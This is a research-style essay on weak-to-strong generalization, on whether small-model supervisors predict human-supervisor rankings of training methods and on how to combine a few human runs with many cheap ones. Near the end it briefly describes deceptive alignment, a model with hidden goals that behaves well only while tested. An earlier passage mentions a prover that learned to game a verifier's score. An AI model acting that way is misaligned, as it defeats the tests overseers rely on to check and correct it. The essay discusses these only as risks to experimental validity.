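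None of these trials used human supervisors. They show how well methods transfer between tasks and between models, which is probably easier than transfer from a small model to people. A human trial of the label-correction method would also have to collect confidence ratings from the supervisors.

The search could also have missed good methods. Wen and colleagues found that approaches based on reinforcement learning, or on giving the student examples in its prompt, mostly failed with their small models. They think these approaches might work with more capable ones.

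### Why the winning score is too high

A search can overstate the benefit of the method it selects, even if nobody games the scoring. Suppose ten methods would all have a PGR of 0.30 with human supervisors, and their small-model scores differ from 0.30 by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.45 on average, so the selected method will appear to be about 0.15 better than a typical one when it has no real advantage.

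Real methods do differ, so suppose their PGRs with people have an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the errors are as large as before. The expected results for the winner are then as follows (assuming normal distributions and errors unrelated to how good a method is):

| Methods in the search | Winner's score with the small model | Winner's PGR with people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
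| 20 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

Searching is still worthwhile, because a larger search finds a method that is better for people. But the small-model score rises twice as fast as the human result, so the overstatement grows from 0.08 to 0.23. The general rule, with each gain measured from the average method, is:

expected gain with people = gain with the small model × V / (V + E)

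V is the variance of the methods' true PGRs with people, and E is the variance of the errors. In the example, both are 0.01, so half of the gain is real.

Repeated runs reduce only the part of E that comes from luck in training. If that part is half of E, even unlimited runs would raise the share of the gain that is real only from one half to two thirds.

A determined search can do worse than this, because agents refine whatever scored well instead of drawing methods at random. They may end up improving mainly the part of the score that is unrelated to results with people. The prover trained only on the verifier's score is an extreme case, since enough training made its answers worse. With a search like that, the scores in the table's human column could start to fall.

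### Testing people after the search

A laboratory that checks agreement beforehand on a set of ordinary methods, to avoid a new human test, may overestimate agreement on the methods a search produces. In the example, the Pearson correlation between the small-model scores and the human results is about 0.71 across all methods but only about 0.38 among the top-scoring tenth. The top methods have similar scores, so the errors account for more of the differences between them. The laboratory needs to choose among these methods, so agreement on the rest is little help.

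The human test should therefore come after the search and include the methods the search selected, with plain fine-tuning as the baseline. It should also be large enough to detect a realistic gain. The winner of 100 methods appears to be 0.35 better than average on the small-model score, but the expected gain with people is only 0.18. Detecting half the gain takes about four times as much data, so a team that sizes its human test using the small-model score could easily miss a real improvement.

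The test should also use new tasks, because a search tunes methods to its tasks as well as to its supervisor. New questions from the same dataset would show whether a method fits particular test items only by chance, but not whether it works on other kinds of data. The agents' methods did well on new chat comparisons and much less well on code. If people had supervised only the chat task, a good result would not have shown whether the method would help them supervise code.

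Human results can also mislead if the laboratory uses them to choose a method. If three finalists are equally good with people and the human experiment has a standard error of 0.07 for each PGR, the one with the highest score will appear about 0.06 better than it is, on average. A second panel could confirm the winner, ideally on another task. If the laboratory instead uses the results to continue the search, the first panel's tasks become part of the search, and the next winner will need to be tested on new tasks.

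## Finding out why the rankings disagree

Suppose that in a matched experiment, the confidence loss is the best method with a small model and the worst with human supervisors. The laboratory knows not to trust the small model's result for this method, but it doesn't know what to fix. If the method failed because people accept too many flawed solutions, a simple correction might be enough. If it failed because the student learned a mistake that most people make, the laboratory probably needs a different method.

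People differ from a small model in several ways, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference makes the rankings disagree. Researchers can change one property of the supervisor at a time and rerun the methods after each change. If the ranking changes, that property is a likely cause of the disagreement.

### Changing one property at a time

The sequence starts with the small model as researchers normally use it and ends with people:

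1. Use the small model's labels with its confidence scores.
2. Drop the scores and keep only its yes or no. A method that filters by confidence now keeps the same number of labels at random.
3. Use a small model that is only as accurate as the people.
4. Match the people's error rates on each class, so that the small model accepts as many correct solutions and as many flawed ones as they do.
5. Use a model trained to imitate the people's labels.
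6. Use the people's own yes-or-no labels.
7. Add the people's confidence ratings.

The student, the items and the settings stay the same throughout.

Researchers can match the small model's error rates to people's by moving the cut-off at which it accepts a solution, but this also changes its accuracy. Suppose people accept 80% of correct solutions and 50% of flawed ones, which makes them 65% accurate on a balanced set. A small model that is 65% accurate with an even-handed cut-off would become slightly less accurate if the cut-off were moved so that it accepted solutions as often as people do. If the model's scores are normally distributed, it would need to be about 66% accurate with an even-handed cut-off to match people after the move. A stronger bias requires a larger correction. Moving the cut-off keeps the small model's own pattern of mistakes, whereas the class-rate control in a matched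 experiment places the errors at random.

Researchers train the imitator on half the human labels, have it label the other half, and then repeat with the halves swapped, so that it never labels an item it was trained on. They should draw each label at random from the imitator's probabilities instead of taking its most likely answer. If people accept a certain kind of flawed solution 60% of the time, an imitator that always gave its most likely answer would accept that kind every time.

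The imitator may also fail to learn what people get right, which would make its labels less accurate than theirs. Tao and Li's small model often failed to match the crowdworkers it learned from, so a good imitator could be hard to train, at least for preferences.

| Change that alters the ranking | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Dropping the scores | The method relied on the small model's confidence |
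| Matching accuracy | The method only suits labels of a certain quality |
| Matching error rates per class | People favour one answer |
| Switching to the imitator | People share mistakes that a model can predict from the item |
| Switching to the people's own labels | Something the imitator missed, such as habits of individual people |
| Adding the people's ratings | People's confidence says more, or less, about correctness than the method needs |

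### A worked example

In this invented example, people judge worked solutions with the 65% accuracy described above. The small model starts at 68%, and the ceiling is 85%. The last three columns give the student's accuracy with each method.

| Labels | Supervisor | Plain fine-tuning | Filtering | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, with scores | 68% | 74% | 76% | 79% |
| Small model, yes or no only | 68% | 74% | 73% | 79% |
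| Matched accuracy | 65% | 72% | 71% | 77% |
| Matched error rates per class | 65% | 70% | 69% | 74% |
| Imitator | 65% | 69% | 68% | 66% |
| People, yes or no only | 65% | 70% | 69% | 67% |
| People, with ratings | 65% | 70% | 69% | 67% |

The two methods fail for different reasons. Filtering loses its lead without the scores, because it is then only training on fewer labels. Adding the people's ratings doesn't restore the lead, so the ratings are a poor guide to which labels are right. The confidence loss does equally well without scores and keeps most of its lead when the class rates change. It does worse than plain fine-tuning only with the imitator, and the result with the people's own labels is similar. It therefore fails because people's mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn from the text of the solutions.

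To find the pattern, the researchers can read the flawed solutions that the imitator predicts people are most likely to accept. Suppose most of them are long and neatly laid out. The researchers then correct the people's labels on those solutions and retrain. For comparison, they retrain with the same number of the people's other mistakes corrected instead. If the confidence loss regains its lead only when the labels on the neat solutions are corrected, that is good evidence that mistakes on those solutions caused the disagreement. Because the corrections require the answer key, this method can diagnose the problem but couldn't be used on a superhuman model.

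Small changes between rows may be noise. Suppose a student's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. With three runs per cell, the change in a method's lead from one row to the next then has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Ten runs per cell would reduce the standard error to 0.6. The whole table would then need about 200 runs and no new human labels, and would cost about $2,000 at the $10 a run assumed earlier.

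Causes can also combine. People's bias towards "correct" might do no harm to accurate labels but a lot of harm to poor ones. The order in which researchers make the changes then affects which one seems to cause the disagreement. To check, researchers can give the original small model only the suspected property. If the ranking doesn't change, that property isn't enough by itself to cause the disagreement.

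### What each kind of method needs

Filtering by confidence works only if supervisors tend to be more confident when they are right. If 2,000 labels are 65% accurate but the most confident fifth are 80% accurate, filtering leaves 400 labels that are more accurate than the full set. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the 400 remaining labels are still 65% accurate. Filtering could do harm if people are most confident about common misconceptions. *Trust Functions* (2026), which concerns learning when to trust a weak supervisor, warns that confidently wrong labels can destabilise a student model when the data shift.

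The same paper cites evidence that a model's internal activity can reflect the right answer even when its output is wrong. A filter that used a small supervisor's internal activity might do very well in a proxy experiment, but it would have no equivalent with human supervisors. Dropping the supervisor's scores should affect *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* less, because it trains a classifier to find the questions that the student can answer alone and uses the student's own answers for those questions.

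The auxiliary confidence loss works only if the student doesn't readily learn the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues increase the weight on the student's own predictions from zero to its full value over the first fifth of training, so the student mostly learns from the supervisor at first. If it has absorbed the supervisor's mistakes by the time the weight is large, the loss reinforces them. This could matter with human supervisors if their errors are easy to learn. When the researchers put the errors on the longest questions, which is a simple pattern, students overfitted to them much faster than to a small model's errors.

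Researchers can measure this copying. A student that was always right would agree with a 65% accurate supervisor on 65% of test items, so agreement of 75% means it has learned some of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that after plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mainly because students repeated fewer mistakes. To make the same check with human supervisors, a team would need people to label a few hundred test items. If students repeat many more of the people's mistakes than of the small model's, the confidence loss's lead should shrink. It may not disappear, since the loss still helped on several tasks when copying was trivial.

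Some methods give more weight to a label when the student and supervisor agree, which relies on the two making largely independent errors. Suppose the untrained student is right on 75% of items and the supervisor on 70%. If their errors are independent, they agree on 60% of items and are right on 87.5% of those. If they are both wrong on 17.5% of items instead of 7.5%, they agree on 80% but are right on only 78% of those. A method that assumes independence, like the label-correction method that Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4, would then be too confident in the labels on which they agree.

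It is unclear whether such methods would do better or worse with people. A small model has usually learned from much the same text as the student, which could give them the same blind spots. But large models also learn popular misconceptions from what people write. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* also relies on agreement, but among supervisors, and starts training only on items where several small models give the same answer. With human supervisors, this method would need several people to label each item, and it would work less well if they shared a misconception.

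The form of the labels can also cancel the effect of a method of this kind. Burns and colleagues tried a loss whose target multiplies the supervisor's probability for each answer by the student's, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It beat plain fine-tuning on two language tasks in early trials. But with a yes-or-no label, the supervisor's probabilities are 1 and 0, so the target equals the label and the method becomes plain fine-tuning. Repeating the small-model experiment with only the labels, without the probabilities, would reveal this before anyone recruited human supervisors.

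Critique-based methods show the supervisor a critique before it gives a label, so they need a supervisor who doesn't simply defer. Suppose the student writes the critiques and its judgments are 80% accurate. A supervisor who always accepts them produces labels that are 80% accurate, which looks like a large improvement over 65%. But those labels just repeat the student's judgments, including its errors, so training on them teaches it nothing new. Since people often side with an adviser who is wrong, these methods could raise the accuracy of human labels and still fail to improve the student. This is an argument rather than an experimental result.

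To test whether supervisors defer to the student's critiques, researchers should collect labels with and without the critique at every stage of the sequence, because the labels now depend on what the student writes. They can then count how often a critique changes a wrong label to a right one and how often it changes a right label to a wrong one. The imitator has to learn from labels that people gave after reading critiques, because an imitator trained on their unaided labels would not reproduce their deference.

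### Similar errors and smaller gains

There is some evidence that students gain less from supervisors who make the same mistakes as they do. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested four small supervisors and three larger students, or 12 pairs, on 15 of the language tasks from the original weak-to-strong experiments. They trained every student with the confidence loss. Before training, they measured how similar each supervisor's predictions were to the student's. For yes-or-no answers without probabilities, their measure is:

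similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the earlier example, chance agreement is 60%, so similarity is 0 when the errors are independent and (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5 when the student and supervisor agree on 80% of items. The independent supervisor is right where the student is wrong on 17.5% of all items, compared with 7.5% for the similar supervisor, so the student has more to learn from the independent one.

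The more similar the supervisor and student models were, the less the student improved (r = −0.85). Much of this correlation was due to differences in accuracy. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explained about 12% of the remaining variation. This association is real but modest, and it may not be causal, because nobody varied similarity while holding everything else fixed.

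On average, students started at 75.1% accuracy and reached 82.5% after training on weak labels, compared with 79.2% for their supervisors and 86.3% for students trained on correct labels. The students trained on weak labels also correctly answered 42% of the items that their supervisor got right but a student trained on correct labels got wrong. Some of that is chance, because just training on a different half of the data changed about a tenth of the answers. But most of it probably came from the supervisor, which suggests that weak labels can add knowledge as well as bring out what the student already knows.

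If people and a small model are equally accurate, the supervisor whose mistakes overlap less with the untrained student's should train the better student. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction with human supervisors. A team can compare the overlaps before training anything by having the people, the small model and the untrained student label a few hundred items with known answers.

I would not rely heavily on this prediction, for three reasons. First, similarity in these experiments depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models on the same task, but replacing a small model with people changes the supervisor, not the task. Second, Goel and colleagues dropped three small supervisors after finding that some students got worse, which happened when the supervisor was less accurate than the untrained student. Non-experts may often be less accurate than the untrained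 student too. Third, the experiments used only one training method, so they cannot show how similarity affects the ranking of methods.

Errors can also be easy to copy even when similarity is low. An untrained student's judgments may not depend on how neat a solution looks, so its mistakes would differ from those of people who prefer neat solutions. The student could still learn that preference within a few hundred labels. The confidence loss would then fail even though similarity was low before training, and only the imitator would reveal the problem.

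### Measuring how well the student fits the labels

A measurement taken after training gets closer to how easily the student learns the supervisor's errors. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call it the misfit: the average squared difference between the trained student's outputs and the supervisor's. They prove that, under certain conditions:

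student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Both errors are average squared differences from the correct answers. In the proof, everything the student could learn is a region, and the supervisor's labels are a point outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest to the labels. If the correct answers also lie in the region, then by a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the labels to the correct answers is at least the squared distance from the labels to the student plus the squared distance from the student to the correct answers.

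Suppose a supervisor gets 35% of yes-or-no items wrong at random, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. Its squared error is 0.35. The student cannot predict which labels are wrong, so its closest fit is to answer 0.65 when the truth is yes and 0.35 when it is no. The misfit is then 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65², or about 0.23, and the student's squared error is 0.35², or about 0.12. After rounding, all its answers are right. If the student could instead reproduce every error, the misfit would be zero and the theorem would not guarantee any improvement.

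Calculating the misfit doesn't require correct answers. If people and a small model are equally accurate but the people's labels produce a smaller misfit on new items, the student learns the people's errors more easily than the small model's. That would be an early warning about the confidence loss.

The theorem assumes squared error and a student that can represent the correct answers. It also assumes that averaging any two functions the student can learn gives another function it can learn, which holds when only the model's last layer is trained but generally not for full fine-tuning. Charikar and colleagues relax some of these assumptions, but this adds error terms to the result. Misfit also doesn't show which method is better, because the theorem requires the student to fit the labels as closely as it can, and the confidence loss is designed to prevent that. A student whose answers were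 unrelated to its labels would have a large misfit and might have learned nothing.

### Equal accuracy, unequal value

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain mathematically why equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students. They cover students that learn in a linear way, such as a simple classifier trained on a frozen model's features. In their main case:

student's error = error with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

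In one example, two supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one and 6 with the other, so in the second case the student is less accurate than its supervisor. The supervisors differ only in whether the student can represent the larger part of their error.

Matching accuracy is therefore an early step in the sequence, but it can't be the last. Li and Cai hold the learner fixed and vary the supervisor. Their result could plausibly extend to training methods too, since changing the method in effect changes the learner, and with it which errors are passed on. A method that keeps the learner from copying a small model's typical errors could still let it copy people's. However, their proofs don't cover the confidence loss, which isn't linear in the labels.

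All the experiments in the paper use synthetic data, so we don't know how often accuracy is misleading in practice. In one simulated group of supervisors, the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. Human errors surely have structure, but nobody has measured whether it is the kind that lowers this correlation.

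Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data are not enough to determine a supervisor's value. They construct two cases with identical items, supervisor labels and trained students, which differ only in the correct answers. In one, the student's error is 1 higher than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 lower. A team could therefore compare people's labels with a small model's on a million items and still not know which would train the better student. Mistakes that people and the small model share are especially hard to find this way, because their labels agree on those items.

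Fairly few correct answers can be enough. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 were enough to tell whether students would beat their supervisors, with a 10% risk of any mistake, when the comparisons were near-duplicates. When the comparisons were independent, the number needed was 175 for two supervisors and 749 for 256 supervisors. Real differences between methods may be smaller than the simulated ones and would then take more answers to detect.

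## How much agreement is enough to rely on small-model results

The tau needed to rely on small-model results depends on how a laboratory will use them. A laboratory that plans to train its next assistant with the winning method needs a more accurate ranking than one that only wants to discard bad methods. The table shows which use each pattern of results in a matched experiment would justify.

| Result of the matched experiment | Justified use of small-model results | What still needs human supervisors |
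|---|---|---|
| Some methods beat plain fine-tuning with one supervisor and lose to it with the other | Finding bugs and estimating costs | Every judgment about which methods help |
| Signs agree, but the order differs | Discarding methods that don't beat plain fine-tuning | Choosing among the rest |
| The order agrees on one task only | Drawing up a shortlist for that task | Every other task |
| The order agrees across several tasks | Choosing among similar methods on similar tasks, if a mistake would be cheap | A trial of the winner before an important deployment, and any new kind of method |
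| The order agrees at small gaps between supervisor and student but less at wide ones | The uses above, up to the widest gap at which the order still agreed | Any wider gap |

None of these patterns justifies copying a method's settings, which carried over poorly in AlpacaFarm although the ranking of methods carried over well.

The row for a single task is strict because rankings may change when the data change. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* reports that weak supervision works much less well when the test data differ from the training data, and that some students then do worse than their supervisors. The supervisors in these tests were all small models.

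The cost of choosing the wrong method depends on the selection regret and on how much a point of accuracy is worth. Suppose the small model's winner is typically 1 point worse with human supervisors than the best method, and a $10,000 human trial would cut that loss to 0.3 points. The trial pays for itself if the laboratory values a point at more than about $14,000. A company training an assistant for millions of users surely does, but a research group choosing a baseline for its next paper may not.

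### What a matching order is worth

When a small model and human supervisors rank three methods in the same order, we can use Bayes' rule to estimate how likely the small model is to be a good stand-in for people. Three methods have six possible orders, so a small model whose results are unrelated to people's would match by chance one time in six. A good stand-in won't always match, because noise can swap two close methods. If it matches 60% of the time, a match is 0.6 ÷ (1/6) = 3.6 times as likely with a good stand-in as with an unrelated model. Someone who thought the two were equally likely before the test would now put the probability of a good stand-in at 3.6/4.6, or about 78%.

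Five methods can be ranked in 120 orders, so a chance match is much rarer. A faithful model will also match less often, because it must order ten pairs correctly instead of three. The table uses an assumed match rate of 30% for the faithful model.

| | Three methods | Five methods |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match if the supervisors are unrelated | 16.7% | 0.8% |
| Chance of a match if the small model is faithful (assumed) | 60% | 30% |
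| Probability that it is faithful, starting from 50%, after a match | 78% | 97% |
| The same, starting from 20% | 47% | 90% |
| The same, starting from 50%, after a mismatch | 32% | 41% |

If small-model and human supervisors rank five methods differently, that is only weak evidence against the small model, because even a small model that predicts human results well will usually put at least one pair in the wrong order. A team should then look at how many pairs differ and by how much.

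The 97% figure depends on the assumption that a model is either faithful or unrelated, and an unrelated model is rarely a serious possibility. Some methods are better or worse with any supervisor, for example because they affect how stable training is, so two supervisors with nothing in common could still rank the methods alike.

A fairer comparison is with labels that have random errors at the same rate. Suppose such labels would reproduce the human order 40% of the time with three methods and 15% of the time with five. A match then raises a 50% probability to only 60% with three methods (a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5) and 67% with five (0.3/0.15 = 2).

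When a laboratory only wants to screen out bad methods, it may not matter why the small-model and human rankings match, because a method that helps with every supervisor will also help with people. The reason matters more when the laboratory must choose between close competitors or judge a new method designed to handle a particular kind of error. In those cases, the small model is useful only if its errors affect the methods in the same way as human errors do. If labels with random errors predict the human ranking equally well, the laboratory doesn't need the small model.

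### Random errors as the standard of proof

Research on image recognition shows how demanding this test can be. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, had three workers on Mechanical Turk label each training image in CIFAR-10. For their hardest set of labels, they used a wrong answer wherever any worker had given one, which made 40% of the labels wrong. They then made a second set with random errors that confused the same categories as often as the first set did, and trained the same network on both sets with eleven methods. The table gives the accuracies for eight of these methods.

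| Method | Human errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| CAL | 85.4% | 85.8% |
| Co-teaching+ | 83.3% | 85.9% |
| Negative label smoothing | 83.0% | 87.0% |
| F-divergence | 82.5% | 86.7% |
| Peer loss | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Forward correction | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Plain training | 77.7% | 86.7% |

DivideMix, which separates the labels that are probably right from the rest and treats the rest as nearly unlabelled, performs best by a wide margin in both columns. If it also performed best with a small model's labels, that would be weak evidence that small-model results predict human ones, because it performs best with random label errors too.

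The other methods are a much better test. With human errors, CAL beat plain training by 7.7 points and Co-teaching+ beat it by 5.6, but both did slightly worse than plain training with random errors. The remaining four all beat plain training with human errors but differed from it by at most 0.3 points with random ones. Across the eight methods in the table, tau between the human-error and random-error results is about −0.1. If training with a small model's errors ranked these methods as training with human errors did, it would therefore provide information that random errors can't.

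The hardest set exaggerates human error because the researchers deliberately chose wrong labels. But on an ordinary set, with one worker's label per image and 17% of the labels wrong, Co-teaching+ still gained 4.7 points with human errors and lost 0.4 points with random ones.

A single set of random errors can give an unusually good or bad result by chance, so a team should average results over several sets. *Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets* (2023), a study of satellite and aerial images, generated each kind of simulated error 30 times per participant. One kind kept the items that a participant had mislabelled and changed only which wrong category they received. This isn't possible in yes-or-no tasks, where each item has only one wrong answer.

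A small model could also be compared with a stronger baseline than random errors. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) presents a way to generate errors that depend on the features of each item, as human errors do, without collecting new human labels. If these simulated errors predicted the human ranking as well as a small model did, they would be the simpler choice.

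Random errors cover only part of the comparison, and the image experiment had no model as a supervisor. In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) come closer to covering the rest. The task was to find the names of people, organisations and places in news sentences. They trained a language model on labels from crowdworkers and, separately, on labels from GPT-3.5 for the same 5,885 sentences, using plain fine-tuning and six methods for handling wrong labels.

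The two rankings disagree badly, with a tau of −0.24. Only two of the six methods have the same sign with both sets of labels. A method that reweights the training examples ranks first with GPT-3.5's labels, but with the crowd's labels it scores 6.6 F1 points below the best method.

Much of the disagreement between the GPT-3.5 and crowdworker rankings could come from noise and differences in label accuracy, rather than from using a model in place of people. The benchmark has two sets of crowd labels from the same workers, and tau between the rankings they produce is only 0.24. The researchers used the answer key to help combine the labels in the second set, which cut the error rate from 37% to 15%. GPT-3.5's labels had a 46% error rate. Each score is also an average of just three runs, and the winning method's score varied by about 4 points between runs.

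One reversal is harder to dismiss because the results varied little between runs. BOND, in which a model learns from another model's confident predictions, gained 3.6 points with the crowdworkers' labels but lost 1.6 with GPT-3.5's. It also gained 2.9 points with labels from an automatic lookup in lists of known names. The lookup predicted the human result for BOND better than GPT-3.5 did, probably because the lookup and the crowdworkers mostly made the same kind of error, missing names, whereas GPT-3.5's most common error was to mark words that weren't names.

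GPT-3.5 is also far larger than the model it supervised, so this was not a weak-to-strong experiment. Merdjanovska and colleagues tried only plain fine-tuning on random errors. Nobody appears to have ranked a set of methods on the same task using human labels, small-model labels and labels with random errors.

Such a test needs many tasks. For each task, researchers would compute tau between people and the small model, subtract tau between people and the random errors, and then average these differences across tasks. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 across tasks, researchers need about 31 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2. The three-task experiment described earlier would have that chance only if the average difference were 0.65 or more.

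### Combining a few human runs with many cheap ones

A laboratory that can afford some human runs doesn't have to decide whether agreement is high enough to rely on small-model results alone. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, criticises the common practice of collecting some human ratings, checking that a language model agrees with them well enough, and then relying on the model alone. An overall agreement score can hide large differences between the aspects being rated. Kim cites work on empathic communication in which expert-model agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The selection method from Unell and colleagues needs about a third fewer human labels to estimate such a score, but the score can still hide these differences.

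Kim proposes a two-stage design. The model rates every item, and people rate a random subset. The differences between the human and model ratings on that subset are used to correct the model's ratings of the rest, so the final estimate still includes human ratings.

In weak-to-strong research, the items would be tasks, and the quantity to estimate would be a method's average gain over plain fine-tuning with human supervisors. Researchers would run the small-model experiment on every task and the human experiment on a few tasks chosen at random. Prediction-powered inference, a closely related technique, combines them like this:

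estimated gain = λ × A + (H − λ × B)

A is the small model's average gain on the tasks without a human run. H is the average gain with people on the tasks with a human run, and B is the small model's average gain on those tasks. The constant λ sets how much the estimate depends on the small model.

Suppose λ is 1 and the method gains 6 points on average over the tasks that only the small model supervised. On the tasks with both supervisors, it gains 5.5 points with the small model and 3.5 with people. The small model's result was 2 points too high on the tasks where researchers could check, so they subtract 2 points from the 6-point average. The estimated gain with human supervisors is therefore 6 + (3.5 − 5.5) = 4 points.

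The correction is essential. When *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) treated a model's predictions as true on several real datasets, the resulting confidence intervals missed the correct value in every case.

The number of human runs depends on how well the small model's gains predict human ones. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives:

n = N × (1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

Here n is the number of human runs needed, n* is the number that would give the same precision without the small model, N is the total number of tasks, and ρ is the correlation across tasks between the two supervisors' gains. In Kim's example, a study that would need 200 human ratings needs only 65 if ρ² is 0.7 and the model rates 2,000 items.

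The table assumes that a laboratory would otherwise need 40 human runs.

| Correlation between gains | ρ² | Human runs, 120 tasks | Human runs, 400 tasks | Human runs, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 33 | 31 | 30 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 24 | 22 | 20 |
| 0.84 | 0.70 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

An uninformative small model doesn't change the number of human runs needed, so the only loss is the cost of running it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Poulet et al., 2026) likewise finds that its formulas reduce to the ordinary ones when the predictions are uninformative. A correlation of 0.5 saves about a fifth of the human runs here. Large savings require a correlation well above 0.8, and no number of small-model runs can reduce the human runs needed below n* × (1 − ρ²).

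Adding more small-model runs can raise the total cost. At the prices assumed earlier, recruiting and paying one panel costs about $1,200 per task, and training students with two methods costs about $60 per supervisor. An experiment with 40 human runs and no small model costs about $50,000. If ρ² is 0.7, reaching the same precision with the help of a small model costs about $27,000 when the small model is run on 120 tasks, but about $40,000 when it is run on 400.

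Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) report the same relationship for machine translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*. When automatic scores are plentiful, the share of human judgments saved is roughly the squared correlation between differences in human scores and differences in automatic scores. Because the correlation must be between differences, a team should correlate the methods' gains rather than the students' raw accuracies. Those accuracies could correlate strongly just because some tasks are easier than others with any supervisor.

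The number of human runs saved depends on the square of the correlation between small-model and human results, so a strong negative correlation saves as many runs as an equally strong positive one. A large saving therefore doesn't show that the two sets of results agree.

The design has some practical limits:

- Researchers must estimate ρ² from a pilot, which may be too optimistic. If they plan 16 human runs for a ρ² of 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, they get the precision of 28 human runs instead of 40. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.
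- Chance differences between panels lower ρ². If only two thirds of the variation in human gains is real, even a perfect small model can't push ρ² above 0.67.
- The usual confidence intervals assume fairly large samples, and six human runs are not enough. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test for small samples, but it assumes that the differences are symmetric around their average.
- There may not be enough tasks. Burns and colleagues had 22 language benchmarks, so reaching 120 would mean splitting benchmarks into subjects that resemble one another.

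Researchers can save a little more by doing more of the human runs where the small model predicts badly. In one of Kim's examples, the model predicts people well on half of the items (ρ² = 0.8) and poorly on the other half (0.3). The best allocation needs 33 human ratings from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in total, while a bad allocation needs 195 for the same precision. The best allocation's advantage over sampling both halves at the same rate was at most 13% in the cases Kim tried, and about 2% when the halves were fairly similar.

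*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) applies the idea item by item, collecting human labels where a model is uncertain, and reports needing over 80% fewer human labels than ordinary methods in some experiments. A laboratory might also want to use the result of one human run to choose the next, for instance to separate two nearly tied methods. Most prediction-powered methods don't allow for that, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) gives a valid method for ranking language models from pairwise comparisons.

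### Tasks that nobody can check

A two-stage estimate applies to the kinds of tasks from which researchers drew the human runs, and those tasks all have known answers. This leads to a more basic objection to relying on small models:

1. To check whether people and small models rank methods alike, researchers must score the students against correct answers.
2. Correct answers exist only where some people are competent at the task.
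3. So nobody can observe agreement on tasks beyond all human competence.

Laboratories most want weak-to-strong methods for harder tasks. If agreement between small-model and human-supervisor results on easier tasks is poor evidence about harder ones, small-model results are least trustworthy for those harder tasks.

The first premise is strong. The best way to combine two supervisors also reverses between the two cases that Li and Cai constructed, which look identical without correct answers. The first supervisor should get a weight of 5/8 in one case and 3/8 in the other. They prove that any procedure without correct answers will, in one of the two cases, be wrong at least half the time about whether the student beats its supervisor.

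They also describe an exception, in which unlabelled data can sometimes be enough if researchers know the exact rule by which each supervisor's training turned correct answers into labels. Researchers might roughly know this rule for a simple model they trained themselves, but nobody knows it for people.

The second premise is too strong. Chess programs can find good moves that no person would, and a computer can check a formal proof that nobody could have written. Researchers could have people and small models supervise students on such tasks and score the students exactly. However, a laboratory with an automatic checker can train directly on the checker's results and has little need for weak supervision. The premise is much more plausible for questions such as whether a complicated plan is safe.

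The argument also applies to experiments with people. If a method works with human supervisors on tasks that experts can check, a laboratory still has to assume that it will work on tasks experts can't check. A laboratory that uses a small model also has to assume that people and small models will continue to agree. The three main replies to the objection each support that second assumption only partly.

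Researchers can measure agreement at several gaps between supervisor and student and see whether it falls as the gap widens. Burns and colleagues assume that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman, perhaps no more than four orders of magnitude of effective computing power beyond their supervisors. Their experiments covered a wider range, so if the assumption holds, the extrapolation to human supervisors may be short. But nobody knows how to place a person on a scale of computing power, so a gap of four orders of magnitude between two models may not correspond to any particular gap between a person and a model.

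Trends fitted to only a few gaps also give imprecise predictions. Suppose tau is 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 at three equally spaced gaps, each with a standard error of 0.15. A straight line predicts 0.5 at the next gap, with a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.95. Three steps beyond the last measurement, the interval would run from about −0.55 to tau's maximum of 1.

A trend could also hold in every experiment and break later if the pretrained model is deceptively aligned, meaning that it has hidden goals that lead it to behave well only while people are testing it. Burns and colleagues list the absence of deceptive alignment among their assumptions.

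Researchers could use sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues proposed for testing oversight techniques, to test the choice of training method. They would choose a method based on small-model results, commit to it, and use it to train a student with non-expert supervisors before any expert reveals the answers. Unlike an ordinary matched experiment, this tests whether the laboratory can make good decisions without the answers.

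If the chosen method beat plain fine-tuning on 20 tasks out of 20, the laboratory could be 95% confident of a success rate above 86% on tasks of that kind. The laboratory would need new tasks each time it revised its procedure. But experts can check all of these tasks, so even a perfect record wouldn't reveal a cause of failure that arises only when a problem is too hard for any expert.

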